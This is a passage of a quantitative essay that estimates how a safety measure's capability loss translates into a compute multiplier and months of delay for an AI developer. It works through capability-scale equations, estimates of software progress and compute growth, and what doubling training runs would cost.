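The straight line becomes unreliable outside the two known points. GPT-4, commonly estimated to have used about ten times the compute of GPT-3.5, scored 15 points higher on a question-answering test. An elaborate agent program raised the score by 39 points over a simpler one. On the extended line, that gain is equivalent to 10^(39/15), or about 400 times the compute, far beyond the tenfold range the two models cover. For a combination of fine-tuning and majority voting on a maths benchmark, the line gave a factor of 1.2 million. The paper calls some of these figures implausibly high. A developer should avoid extrapolating by choosing a baseline small enough to score below the penalised model.

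The multiplier is meaningless for abilities that barely improve with pretraining compute. D is close to zero for these abilities, so a penalty would convert to an enormous multiplier. The clearest case is InstructGPT, whose training was worth more than a 3,900-fold increase in compute when measured by raters' preferences, but nothing on many standard language benchmarks. The first figure is so large partly because bigger versions of GPT-3 were not much better at following instructions. The seven-point fall that Sun and colleagues found on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, might be another example. A hundredfold increase in pretraining compute might not reverse it, while a better fine-tuning recipe might do so with little compute.

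The baselines also have to use the same training recipe as the penalised model, with model size and data well balanced at each level of compute. The 540-billion-parameter model PaLM had too little training data for its size. This narrowed its lead over smaller versions and inflated the compute-equivalent gains calculated from it. An undertrained large baseline would inflate a penalty's multiplier in the same way, by making D too small.

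Other companies' models are poor substitutes. Ho and colleagues point out that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. A developer's multiplier would therefore differ about fivefold depending on which of the two it used as its reference.

The developer should also be careful about applying a multiplier from a small test to a large model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM, using models with fewer than 30 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower loss, which takes more compute. Other changes, including the choice of optimiser and a set of refinements to the transformer since 2017, gave about the same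 multiplier at every scale tested. A test at one scale can't show whether the multiplier for a safety penalty would change with scale or stay about the same.

The product of separate multipliers may not equal their combined effect either. In the same paper, all the improvements together were worth a factor of 7.9, while the product of their individual values was 21.7. A developer that adopts several safety measures should test them together, because multiplying their separate penalties could overstate the total if the measures interfere with the model in the same way, or understate it if they increase each other's penalties.

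### Using a fitted capability scale

The capability scale of Ho and colleagues offers a way to estimate m without training any smaller baselines. It rests on two equations:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C = k ln(F) + b

In these equations, C is the model's capability, not its compute, and D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. The slope α controls how quickly the score rises with capability, and is large when the questions are about equally hard. F is the number of operations used in training, and k is the scaling slope. The constant b reflects the quality of the algorithms and data, so a model with a higher b is more capable for the same compute.

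To get from a score drop to a multiplier, the developer first undoes the logistic function. Its inverse is the logit, ln(s/(1−s)) for a score s, so the first equation becomes:

logit(s) = α(C − D)

Both versions of the model take the same test, so subtracting one equation from the other cancels D. If the logit falls by Δlogit, the model has lost Δlogit/α units of capability.

The second equation gives the compute needed to win that capability back. Multiplying F by m adds k ln(m) to C. This assumes that the safety measure lowers b and leaves k alone, so that extra compute is as useful to the penalised method as to the ordinary one. Setting k ln(m) equal to Δlogit/α and solving for m gives:

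m = exp(Δlogit / (αk))

Ho and colleagues estimate an average k of 0.168. The slope α differs between benchmarks, and only the ratios between slopes are meaningful, so they fixed the slope of WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, at 1. The examples below use an illustrative α of 4. On a benchmark with that slope, a frontier that gains 0.55 units a year would rise from 50 to 90 percent in that year.

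For a drop from 60 to 50 percent, the logit falls from 0.405 to 0. The multiplier is exp(0.405 / (4 × 0.168)) = exp(0.603), or about 1.8. For a drop from 90 to 80 percent, the logit falls from 2.197 to 1.386, a difference of 0.811, and the multiplier is exp(1.207), or about 3.3.

Both drops are ten points, but the one near the top of the scale is twice as large in logits because the odds of a correct answer fall by a larger factor. They fall from 1.5 to 1 in the first example, a factor of 1.5, and from 9 to 4 in the second, a factor of 2.25, or 1.5 squared. The multiplier is squared too, rising from 1.83 to 3.34.

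### How much depends on the shape of the curve

The difference between 1.8 and 3.3 comes from the S-shape of the logistic function. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0 and 100 percent, and it predicted held-out scores about as well. If the line is as steep as the middle of the S-curve with α = 4, a ten-point drop equals 0.10 units of capability anywhere on the scale. Both drops then give m = exp(0.10/0.168), or 1.8. Because the two curves predict scores about equally well, the 3.3 is much less certain than the 1.8. There is still good reason to expect some flattening near the top, because the last questions a strong model fails tend to be the hardest.

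Guessing and faulty questions also change the result. On a test with four options per question, random guessing scores 25 percent on average. If the S-curve runs from 25 to 100 percent, scores of 60 and 50 are 47 and 33 percent of the way up. With the same α and k, the multiplier for that drop rises from 1.8 to 2.3. If errors in the answer key prevent any model from scoring above 95, the drop from 90 to 80 converts to a multiplier of 6.1 instead of 3.3.

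The choice of α can matter even more. With α = 4, the fall in average score from 49 to 45 percent in *Alignment Pretraining* gives a multiplier of 1.3. Some of the benchmarks in that average are older common-sense tests that resemble WinoGrande, and with WinoGrande's slope of 1 the multiplier would be 2.6. If a benchmark's slope is unknown, a developer can estimate it by running the benchmark on models that are already on the capability scale. For example, GPT-4o has a capability of 1.77 and GPT-5 has 2.65, a difference of 0.88. If they scored 30 and 93.5 percent, their logits would differ by 3.51, and α would be 3.51/0.88 = 4.0.

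Using one benchmark also assumes that the penalty is general. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models do better than their capability number predicts on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. If a safety measure damaged only coding and the developer tested only coding, the loss would look general. Testing both versions on many benchmarks and fitting one capability number to each version reduces this problem. The fit takes a few seconds and also supplies the slopes. The multiplier is then exp(ΔC/k), where ΔC is the difference in capability between the two versions.

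### Why k is the weak point

Even with many benchmarks, the developer still needs k, which can't be estimated from scores alone. To isolate the effect of compute, Ho and colleagues needed families of models that share a training recipe but differ in compute. They used three Llama families, with only four models in each. They left out distilled models, which learn partly from a larger model's outputs, because the compute of the final training run doesn't account for everything that went into them. Including distilled models added one family, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The table shows how much including them matters, with α = 4 throughout.

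| Models used to estimate k | k | m for a drop from 60 to 50 | m for a drop from 90 to 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 2.3 | 5.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.15 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| Average of the three Llama families | 0.168 | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Llama 1 | 0.18 | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| All models with known compute | 0.22 | 1.6 | 2.5 |

A low k means compute adds little capability, so the developer needs more of it to recover a given loss. Because k is in the exponent, the uncertainty in the multiplier grows with the penalty. Across the Llama families, the multiplier ranges from 1.7 to 2.3 for the smaller loss and from 2.8 to 5.4 for the larger one. The same uncertainty affects the paper's estimate of software progress.

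The last row uses far more data but has a known bias. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so a line through all of them attributes some of the algorithmic improvement to compute. This makes k too high and the multiplier too low. The family estimates avoid that problem, but they come from a handful of models that predate the reasoning models now at the frontier. Ho and colleagues also warn that k may change with scale or with new algorithms. An improvement might save more compute in a run of 10²⁵ operations than in one of 10²¹, but they didn't have enough data to test this.

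A developer can avoid taking k from Llama by training a smaller baseline of its own. The formula uses only the product αk, the rise in this benchmark's logit per unit of the natural logarithm of compute. In the earlier example, baselines with 10²⁵ and 10²⁴ operations scored 60 and 24 percent. Their logits are 0.405 and −1.153, and their compute differs by a factor of 10, so αk = 1.558 / ln(10) = 0.68. The drop from 60 to 54 percent lowers the logit by 0.245, so m = exp(0.245/0.68) = 1.4. This is close to the 1.5 from straight-line interpolation because the drop is near the middle of the scale. A third baseline, with perhaps 3 × 10²⁴ operations, would help show whether the logit rises linearly with the logarithm of compute.

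## How fast effective compute grows

Besides the multiplier m, Route A requires g, the yearly growth in the frontier's effective compute. Nobody can observe g directly, so researchers usually estimate it by multiplying the yearly growth in training compute by the yearly rate of software progress. If training compute grows by a factor of 5 and software improves by a factor of 6, g is 30. The product is correct only if each improvement is counted in just one of the two rates, and some improvements can easily be counted in both.

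### Training compute

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a regularly updated dashboard, shows that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Epoch AI gives a 90 percent interval of fourfold to sixfold a year, so this is the more precisely known of the two components of g.

In July 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch was still the one for Grok 4, which xAI had released a year earlier. That run used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Fivefold growth per year would put the largest run of mid-2026 at about 2.5 × 10²⁷. Developers of closed models may have reached that level, but there are no public estimates to confirm it, so applying the fivefold rate to 2026 is an extrapolation.

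Successive models from one company can also depart from the trend. GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released about five months earlier, according to a 2025 article listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. OpenAI had put more effort into post-training a smaller model. Post-training is the stage after pretraining that includes learning from human feedback and practising reasoning.

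GPT-5 was nevertheless much more capable, scoring 2.65 on the scale of Ho and colleagues, compared with 2.09 for GPT-4.5. With their average scaling slope of k = 0.168, making that gain with an unchanged recipe would have taken exp(0.56/0.168), or about 28 times the compute. If GPT-5 did use less compute, the whole gain must have come from better training methods and longer reasoning when the model answers. These two models alone can't give a useful growth rate, because training compute would appear to shrink and software progress would look implausibly fast. The fivefold rate describes many frontier models over several years.

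### Where the extra compute comes from

Training compute grows because developers spend more and because each dollar buys more performance. Epoch's dashboard shows that training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year and that an average dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49 percent more performance each year since 2023. Multiplying the two gives 3.5 × 1.49 = 5.2, close to the measured fivefold annual growth in training compute.

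The match is partly luck, since the chip figure covers only the years since 2023. Chip performance per dollar was also nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips came to dominate new spending. Epoch AI also compares Nvidia's GB300 with the P100 from 2016. The GB300 is about 200 times as fast and costs 5.5 times as much in constant dollars, so its performance per dollar is about 37 times as high. That is also growth of 49 percent a year over nine years.

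Pilz and colleagues (2025) compiled data on more than 500 AI supercomputers. According to their summary, reprinted by Human Progress, performance grew 2.5-fold a year from 2019 to 2025, while hardware costs and power requirements doubled every year. According to Epoch AI, GPT-3's two-week training run in 2020 would take less than two hours on xAI's Colossus. BOND's *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an investor report that reproduces Epoch's chart, attributes the growth equally to the number of chips and the performance of each chip, which both rose 1.6-fold a year.

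Training runs have also become longer. Epoch AI estimates that their length has grown by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020. Developers may also be using a larger share of each chip's peak speed. Epoch AI finds that this share has risen by a factor of 1.1 a year, though it has figures for only 22 models.

Multiplying the annual growth in supercomputer performance, run length and utilisation gives 2.5 × 1.4 × 1.1 = 3.9, which is less than the fivefold growth in training compute. This is probably because the number of chips in a training run has grown faster than the number in the leading supercomputers. Epoch attributes 40 to 48 percent of compute growth, on a logarithmic scale, to the number of chips. At fivefold growth, that is a factor of about 2 a year, compared with 1.6 for the leading supercomputers. Using 2 instead of 1.6 brings the product close to 5.

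| Breakdown | Yearly growth factors | Product |
|---|---|---|
| By money | Spending 3.5, chip performance per dollar 1.49 | 5.2 |
| By machines | Number of chips 2, performance per chip 1.6, run length 1.4, utilisation 1.1 | 4.9 |

The two rows describe the same growth, since the extra spending pays for the extra chips and the longer runs, so a developer should use only one. Multiplying the spending row by the growth in supercomputers and run length would give growth of about 18 times a year, several times the true rate.

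Some of these parts may soon grow more slowly. Epoch AI expects training runs longer than about nine months to be uneconomical, and on current trends developers will reach that limit around 2027. If run length stopped growing and nothing replaced it, the fivefold rate would fall to 5/1.4 = 3.6-fold. Developers could make up the difference with more chips, but the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows only 2.5-fold a year. Epoch points out that the top laboratories' computing power has grown faster than the world's total because they have taken a larger share of it, which they can't do forever.

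A company's total compute is a poor proxy for its training compute, because the compute available for a final training run can grow at quite a different rate. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's total compute grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, or roughly fourfold a year. But about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to running models for users, a larger share than in 2024, and most of its research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs.

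### Two ways to estimate software progress

The more direct method fixes a capability level and measures how quickly the compute needed to reach it falls. Anson Ho, first author on the capability-scale paper, calls this the "lines on a graph" approach in his 2026 essay for Epoch AI's newsletter.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applies this method to models from 2023 to 2025. It measures capability with Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, and fits a separate line at each capability level. The median line gives a factor of 16 a year, and an average of the lines, weighted by the researcher's own judgement, gives about 60.

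The other method fits a statistical model that relates capability to training compute and release date across AI models. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, a 2024 paper by Ho and others, used hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found a factor of about 3 a year. Many forecasts relied on this figure, but it covers only pretraining, and its data end before reasoning models appeared.

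Ho and colleagues also used a statistical model for their capability scale. They took k = 0.168 from the Llama families and subtracted the contribution of compute, k ln(F), from the capability of each frontier model. The remainder, b, rose by 0.297 units a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168) = 5.9 a year, which they round to 6.

In his essay, Ho reviews the published estimates and gives a best guess of 10 for all training, including post-training. He says this guess might change from one day to the next.

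| Source | Method | Data | Yearly factor | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* | Mainly a statistical model | Models from 2012 to 2023, pretraining only | 3 | 1.5 to 64 (95 percent, recalculated with newer data) |
| Ho and colleagues | Statistical model | Frontier models, excluding distilled ones | 6 | 1 to 50 (across three Llama families) |
| MIRI | Lines on a graph | Models from 2023 to 2025 | 16 to 60 | 2 to 200 (80 percent, for its overall estimate of 20) |
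| Ho's essay for Epoch AI | Judgement | Published estimates | 10 | 2 to 50 (80 percent) |

Estimates of software progress depend on the method, even within one dataset. Ho and colleagues' estimate fell from 6× to 2.7× a year when they estimated k from all models instead of the Llama families. It rose to 9× when they tracked the models with the best algorithms and data at each date instead of the most capable models. Their own version of the lines-on-a-graph method gave a median of 10×, with individual results from 2× to 400×.

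MIRI's higher numbers also measure a somewhat different quantity, which is how little compute anyone needs to match a capability that another model already has. Catching up is easier because a company can train on the stronger model's outputs and already knows that the capability is achievable. A company at the frontier lacks these advantages, so catch-up rates are probably too high for g. They might matter to a safety-minded developer that has fallen behind and can learn from its rivals' models.

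### Weaknesses in the estimates

The 2024 paper assumed that everyone had equally good software (algorithms and data) at any given time, which Ho now calls clearly false. If companies with better software also tend to use more compute, a statistical analysis may not be able to separate how much each improved their AI models. Parker Whitfill, another researcher, has argued that this could bias the estimate in either direction, and that the true rate might be up to nine times lower.

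These differences can make lines on a graph even less reliable. Treating the fivefold compute gap between Grok 4 and GPT-5 as a month of software progress would imply growth by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year. Most of that gap presumably existed between the two companies before either model came out. One of MIRI's capability levels gives a factor of about 30,000 a year, which is why Ho trusts the median more than individual lines.

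Distillation also inflates the estimates. DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97 percent of BERT's capability with 3 percent of the training compute. This apparent 33-fold efficiency gain was possible only because someone had already trained BERT. Distillation can reduce the compute needed for an existing capability without advancing the frontier. Ho and colleagues' estimate fell only from 6 to 5 when they included distilled models. But developers don't always disclose distillation, so some distilled models were probably already in the data.

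Developers may also train for particular benchmarks. A newer model can then match an older one's score with less compute while being worse at work that the benchmark doesn't cover. Ho thinks this should lower the estimates only slightly, because models carry over some of what they learn to other tasks.

Public figures for training compute often leave out post-training, which can make software progress look faster than it is. Suppose a new model uses 10²⁵ operations for pretraining and another 10²⁵ for post-training. If only the pretraining is counted, the model seems twice as efficient as it is. Multiplying the resulting estimate of software progress by a compute growth rate that includes post-training would count the same operations twice. Studies restricted to pretraining instead underestimate progress because they miss the gains from post-training. By one estimate that Ho cites, early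 reasoning models improved results on benchmarks such as GPQA by about as much as a 10-fold increase in compute would.

Despite these problems, Ho still thinks progress is fast, because different methods all produce rates of several times a year. He also notes that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does much better than GPT-3 on MMLU with about the same training compute. From the relationship between compute and scores in other GPT models, he calculates software progress of 2 to 5 times a year. This estimate relies on only one benchmark, but it avoids comparing models trained with very different amounts of compute.

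### Gains that grow with scale

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* estimates that total efficiency grew by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tries to trace that gain to particular inventions by retraining small models with and without them.

The researchers changed one part of a small transformer at a time, such as its optimiser or the way it represents the order of words. They then measured how much compute it needed to reach a fixed loss. Most changes were worth less than a factor of 2. They then multiplied the combined gain of 7.9 over the LSTM by rough published estimates for three improvements they hadn't tested:

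- a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word
- a factor of 3 for better data
- a factor of 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into pieces

The total was about 76, which left a factor of 290 unexplained.

To see whether scale could explain the gap, they trained transformers and LSTMs of different sizes. They estimated that no model could reach a loss below 1.9 on this text, and subtracted that amount from each model's loss. The remaining loss fell in proportion to C^(−0.093) for transformers, where C is training compute, but more slowly for LSTMs, in proportion to C^(−0.067).

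Because of this difference in exponents, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or C^1.39, to match a transformer trained with compute C. The transformer's advantage therefore grows as C^0.39, so every tenfold increase in its compute makes the advantage about 2.4 times larger. By contrast, the refinements made to the transformer since 2017 barely changed its exponent, which is 0.093 with them and 0.089 without them.

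A second gain that depends on scale comes from how developers divide compute between model size and training data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended spending most additional compute on larger models. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla paper showed that developers should increase model size and data at the same rate. The researchers calculated the value of this correction from published formulas instead of measuring it in new training runs.

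They then extended their results to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for training runs in 2023:

| Source of the gain | Estimated factor in 2023 |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers with the 2020 division of compute | 352 |
| Chinchilla's correction | 3.7 |
| Improvements that don't depend on scale | 2.6 |
| Total | About 3,360 |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale. A 3,360-fold gain over 11 years works out to a factor of 2.1 a year. That gain falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5, and the remainder could come from better data or from inventions the researchers didn't study.

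The weakest step is the extrapolation. Ho notes that the LSTM experiments stayed below 10¹⁷ operations, so the 2023 figure lies about five orders of magnitude beyond them. When the researchers varied the gap between the two exponents by 25 percent in either direction, holding the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The yearly rate varied less, from about 1.8 to 2.6. They also acknowledge that more careful tuning might have improved the LSTMs at larger scales. An earlier version of the paper extrapolated to 10²³ operations and found a total above 20,000, or 2.23 a year.

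If the finding holds, the usual way of calculating g has a problem, because the result depends on the baseline architecture. Developers who invented nothing new but kept training larger transformers would become more efficient every year relative to LSTMs, since the transformer's advantage grows with scale, but not relative to the transformers they already use. In the paper's example, the efficiency of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers grows about 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers.

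The conversion to months should use the developer's current recipe as its reference. The multiplier m compares two versions of that recipe, so the growth rate should measure how much more compute the same recipe would need to match next year's frontier. It should exclude the transformer's growing lead over the LSTM. Estimates that go back to 2012 may therefore overstate the relevant software progress.

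The paper can't show how large that progress is, because it leaves out post-training and inventions after 2023. Ho thinks better data explains much of what remains. Developers spend billions of dollars on data, including synthetic text and practice environments for reinforcement learning. He also observes that capabilities improved in the year before his essay without much growth in training compute, which better data can explain more easily than gains from scale.

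### Engineering gains counted twice

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Steven Byrnes argues that the core learning algorithm has improved much more slowly than the usual figures suggest. He thinks improvements other than the transformer have made training perhaps 10 times more efficient since 2018, or about 30 percent a year. This figure also excludes better data and methods for handling long texts. Byrnes relies heavily on the LSTM experiments, so his view isn't independent evidence, and he says he has no experience of training language models.

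His more useful point for calculating g is that engineering work that keeps chips busy can be counted twice. Suppose a developer doubles its chips, but communication between them becomes a bottleneck and utilisation drops from 60 to 40 percent. Engineers then bring it back to 60 percent. The developer now performs twice as many operations as it did before adding the chips. Someone who records a twofold rise in compute and a 1.5-fold improvement in software would calculate a threefold gain, when the real gain is twofold.

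New hardware can also lead to double counting. Some chips run faster when they store numbers with fewer bits, but engineers may have to adapt the training method before it works well at that precision. If this makes training 1.3 times cheaper, the gain could count as better hardware or better software, but it should be counted only once. Epoch estimates training compute from the operations a run actually uses, so the fivefold rate already includes utilisation gains, and they shouldn't be counted again under software.

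Byrnes suspects that such double counting explains a claim by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that efficiency improves about fourfold a year, which would compound to about 16,000-fold over seven years. Amodei said that his figure included both efficiency and hardware, so it doesn't measure software alone. However, he was describing the rate in 2025, and the rate may have been lower in earlier years. Anthropic's private data could also show gains that outsiders can't see.

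As a check, Byrnes compares GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, with nanochat, a recent small model that matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73. The cost fell by a factor of about 600 in seven years. Byrnes suggests the following split:

- 6 from cheaper hardware
- 5 from better learning algorithms
- 2.5 from engineering
- 8 from better data

Excluding hardware, the gain is a factor of 100, or about 1.9x a year. The split between hardware and other gains is a guess, and the comparison uses a very small model, so it could miss gains that appear only at larger scales.

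Savings in running a finished model don't belong in g either. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) finds that the price of a given benchmark performance falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, but this is the price of using models, not training them.

### Checking the product

The capability scale offers another way to calculate g, without separating compute from software. Rearranging the earlier equation v = k × ln(g) gives g = exp(v/k). For the yearly gain of 0.55 units that Ho and colleagues measured, the result is:

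g = exp(0.55/0.168) = exp(3.27) = 26

Multiplying the growth in training compute by their estimate of software progress gives 5 × 6 = 30. This is close to the other result, 26, and the difference is even smaller in the conversion, which uses the logarithm of g (3.3 for 26 and 3.4 for 30).

However, the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the 6 comes from the same capability scores and the same k as the 26. Dividing 26 by 5.9, the unrounded software estimate, gives 4.5, which is roughly how fast training compute must have grown among the models in the paper's data. The check adds only that 4.5 is close to Epoch's separate estimate of 5, which draws on many of the same public compute figures.

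The check doesn't test k at all. The next table repeats it with the slope from each Llama family.

| Models used to estimate k | k | g from the capability trend | Software progress | Five times software progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 98 | 20 | 100 |
| Average of the three families | 0.168 | 26 | 6 | 30 |
| Llama 1 | 0.18 | 21 | 5 | 25 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 16 | 4 | 20 |

The two methods agree fairly well in every row, even though g ranges from 16 to about 100. A wrong value of k would make both results wrong in the same direction. The capability trend is also uncertain. With the average slope, its 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 0.67 units a year gives a g between 15 and 54. The frontier has also risen faster since 2024.

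The uncertainty in k matters less when the developer also used k to find m. For a fall from 60 to 50 percent on the earlier illustrative benchmark, the multiplier is 1.8 with the average slope and 2.3 with the slope from Llama 3.1. If the developer pairs each multiplier with the matching g from the table, 26 for the first and 98 for the second, the lag is the same because k cancels. Pairing 2.3 with 26 would make the lag 40 percent too long.

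This cancellation doesn't happen when the developer measured m directly, for example by finding that the safer method needs twice the compute, so the developer has to choose g on its own merits. A central value of 30 is reasonable, with 10 and 50 as alternatives, which correspond to software progress of 2x and 10x a year. The lower value allows for the possibility that much of the measured progress came from scale, and the higher uses Ho's best guess. Neither is a firm limit, since the top of Ho's interval would put g at 250.

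## Converting a doubled compute requirement into months

Suppose a safer training method needs twice the compute of the ordinary one, so m = 2. Route A gives the delay in months as 12 × ln(2) / ln(g), but the right value of g depends on how the developer makes up the loss. If its compute and software both keep growing, it can catch up by waiting a few months. If only one of them is growing, the wait is longer. A developer that can afford a larger training run may not have to wait at all.

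| How the developer makes up the loss | Yearly growth | Months to recover a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Compute and software both grow at the frontier's pace | 30× | 2.4 |
| Software improves, compute stays fixed | 3×, 6× or 10× | 7.6, 4.6 or 3.6 |
| Compute grows, recipe stays fixed | 5× | 5.2 |
| Chips get cheaper, budget and recipe stay fixed | 1.49× | 21 |
| Chips get cheaper and software improves, budget stays fixed | 1.49 × 6 = 8.9× | 3.8 |
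| The same cluster runs for twice as long | – | The length of the original run |
| The developer uses twice as many chips | – | None, if chips are available |

The months in the table are the time the developer needs to reach today's frontier, which can differ from how far behind its current model is. A model trained today with half the effective compute is about as good as the frontier was 2.4 months ago, whatever happens to the developer's resources afterwards. The two figures match only if the developer grows as fast as the frontier. A slower developer would fall behind even without the safety measure, and the penalty delays it by the number of months in the table relative to its own schedule.

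### Waiting for growth

The 2.4-month delay applies to a developer that would otherwise be at the frontier and whose compute is growing as fast as its rivals'. The developer trains a weaker model now, and its compute grows by the missing factor of 2 over those 2.4 months. Each further doubling adds the same delay, so a fourfold requirement delays the developer by 4.9 months. GRAM's multiplier of 1.06 corresponds to a delay of about six days.

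Large training runs happen only a few times a year, so the actual wait may be longer. If the next run finishes six months from now, customers wait six months for a model at least as good as today's frontier. By then the developer's effective compute has grown more than fivefold, so the new model is well past today's frontier, though still 2.4 months behind the frontier at its release.

Waiting for software progress alone makes sense if something caps the developer's compute, such as export controls, an electricity shortage or a legal limit on training runs. The 7.6-month figure is based on the older estimate of software progress, which covers only pretraining. The 4.6-month figure is based on the estimate by Ho and colleagues, and the 3.6-month figure on Ho's later best guess.

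All three may be too short, because researchers estimated these rates while training runs were growing. Some improvements save a larger share of compute in larger runs, as the transformer appears to do compared with the LSTM. A developer whose runs stay the same size misses the part of the gain that comes from scaling up. Suppose that half of a sixfold yearly gain, on a logarithmic scale, depends on larger runs. The developer then keeps a factor of √6, or 2.4 a year, and its wait doubles from 4.6 to 9.3 months. Nobody has measured how much of the gain depends on larger runs for current models.

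A developer with limited compute can learn from companies that have more. At MIRI's catch-up rates of 16- to 60-fold a year, it would make up for a doubled compute requirement in two to three months. But training on the outputs of a model without the safety measure might bring back the behaviour the measure was meant to prevent.

Compute growth alone is the right rate to use for a developer that keeps its recipe fixed. The developer may do so because it has tested the recipe's safety and doesn't want to repeat the tests after every change, or because newer algorithms don't work with the safer method. The 90 percent interval for compute growth is fourfold to sixfold a year, which gives a wait of 6.0 to 4.6 months for a doubling.

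A developer who has a fixed budget and relies only on cheaper chips has the longest wait in the table. At Epoch AI's rate of 49 percent more performance per dollar each year, a doubling takes 21 months. The 90 percent interval for that rate is 36 to 66 percent, which gives a wait of 16 to 27 months. These figures are adjusted for inflation, so they assume the budget rises with prices. If it doesn't, the rate is 45 percent and the wait is 22 months.

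During the slow period before mid-2024, performance per dollar grew by only 6 percent a year, a pace at which doubling would take almost 12 years. But chips bought in 2025 averaged 91 percent more performance per dollar than those bought in 2024, so a developer that started waiting in 2024 could have recovered nearly the whole penalty in a year. These figures use purchase prices and peak speeds, but OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, and rental prices may not change at the same rate.

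The 21-month wait applies only if a developer's budget and training recipe are both frozen, and few developers are likely to be in that position. A university laboratory might have a flat budget for years, but it would usually adopt better algorithms as they appeared. Software progress of 6× a year would cut its wait from 21 months to 3.8.

### Paying for a larger run

Instead of waiting for growth, a developer can run the same cluster for twice as long. If the original run would have taken three months, the model arrives three months late. Waiting 2.4 months and then training for three would take 5.4 months, while doubling the run takes six. For a developer growing at the frontier's pace, extending the run is faster than waiting only if the original run would have taken less than 2.4 months. If the developer's compute is fixed and its software improves 6× a year, the threshold is 4.6 months.

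A speaker in an Epoch AI discussion of AI in 2040 gives two reasons why developers avoid longer training runs. First, algorithms and hardware keep improving, so a run that starts later goes faster, and the cluster can do other work until then. Second, developers make quick progress on post-training and products and want to release the results soon.

The developer could instead use twice as many chips and finish on time. The penalty is then extra spending rather than a delay, and its size depends on how much of the developer's work needs the extra compute. The final training run, which produces the released model, uses a small part of research compute, and most of the rest goes to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates the final run's share for OpenAI and for two Chinese companies,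 MiniMax and Z.ai, that disclosed their spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. The last column is calculated from these estimates.

| Company | Research compute spending | Share spent on final runs | Cost of doubling final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

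The shares are rough because Denain and Wu had to assume how efficiently the companies used their chips and what they paid per hour. MiniMax's figure also depends heavily on one model, Hailuo 02, whose training cost they could only estimate at between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share would be about 12 percent. The OpenAI figure leaves out what Epoch AI calls "derisking runs", the experiments that prepare for a final run.

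Doubling all of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 would have cost another $5 billion, about ten times as much as doubling the final runs. Only the final runs need doubling if the safety measure affects only the released model, for example because the developer adds it late in training. If the measure changes pretraining, the developer may also need to run its experiments with the safer method, since results from the ordinary method might not carry over. Each experiment would then cost twice as much, and the total extra cost would be closer to $5 billion.

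Even the smaller bill is large in absolute terms, but frontier budgets are growing quickly. Epoch AI cites a projection that OpenAI's research compute spending would reach about $9 billion in 2025. The $480 million is about an eighth of that year's increase. In an August 2026 case study of Anthropic, Epoch AI argues that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier compute.

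If chips are scarce, part of the extra cost becomes a delay while the developer waits for deliveries. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total compute grows roughly fourfold a year, and a developer growing at that rate would need about six months to double its total compute. But if final training runs use 9.6 percent of its compute, the same share they took of OpenAI's research spending, the developer could double the compute for those runs by adding 9.6 percent to its total, which would take only about 0.8 months.

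The developer could also take the chips from its own experiments. Doubling a final run from 9.6 to 19.2 percent of a fixed research budget leaves 80.8 percent for everything else instead of 90.4, a cut of about a tenth. The model comes out on time, but the developer learns less from its experiments and its software may improve more slowly afterwards, though nobody has a good estimate of how much more slowly.

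### How uncertain the months are

The table shows how the 2.4-month figure changes with the rate of software progress. It holds compute growth at 5× a year and uses three software rates from Ho, which are the bottom of his 80 percent interval, his best guess, and the top of the interval.

| Software progress | g | ln(g) | Months to recover a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 10 | 2.30 | 3.6 |
| 10× | 50 | 3.91 | 2.1 |
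| 50× | 250 | 5.52 | 1.5 |

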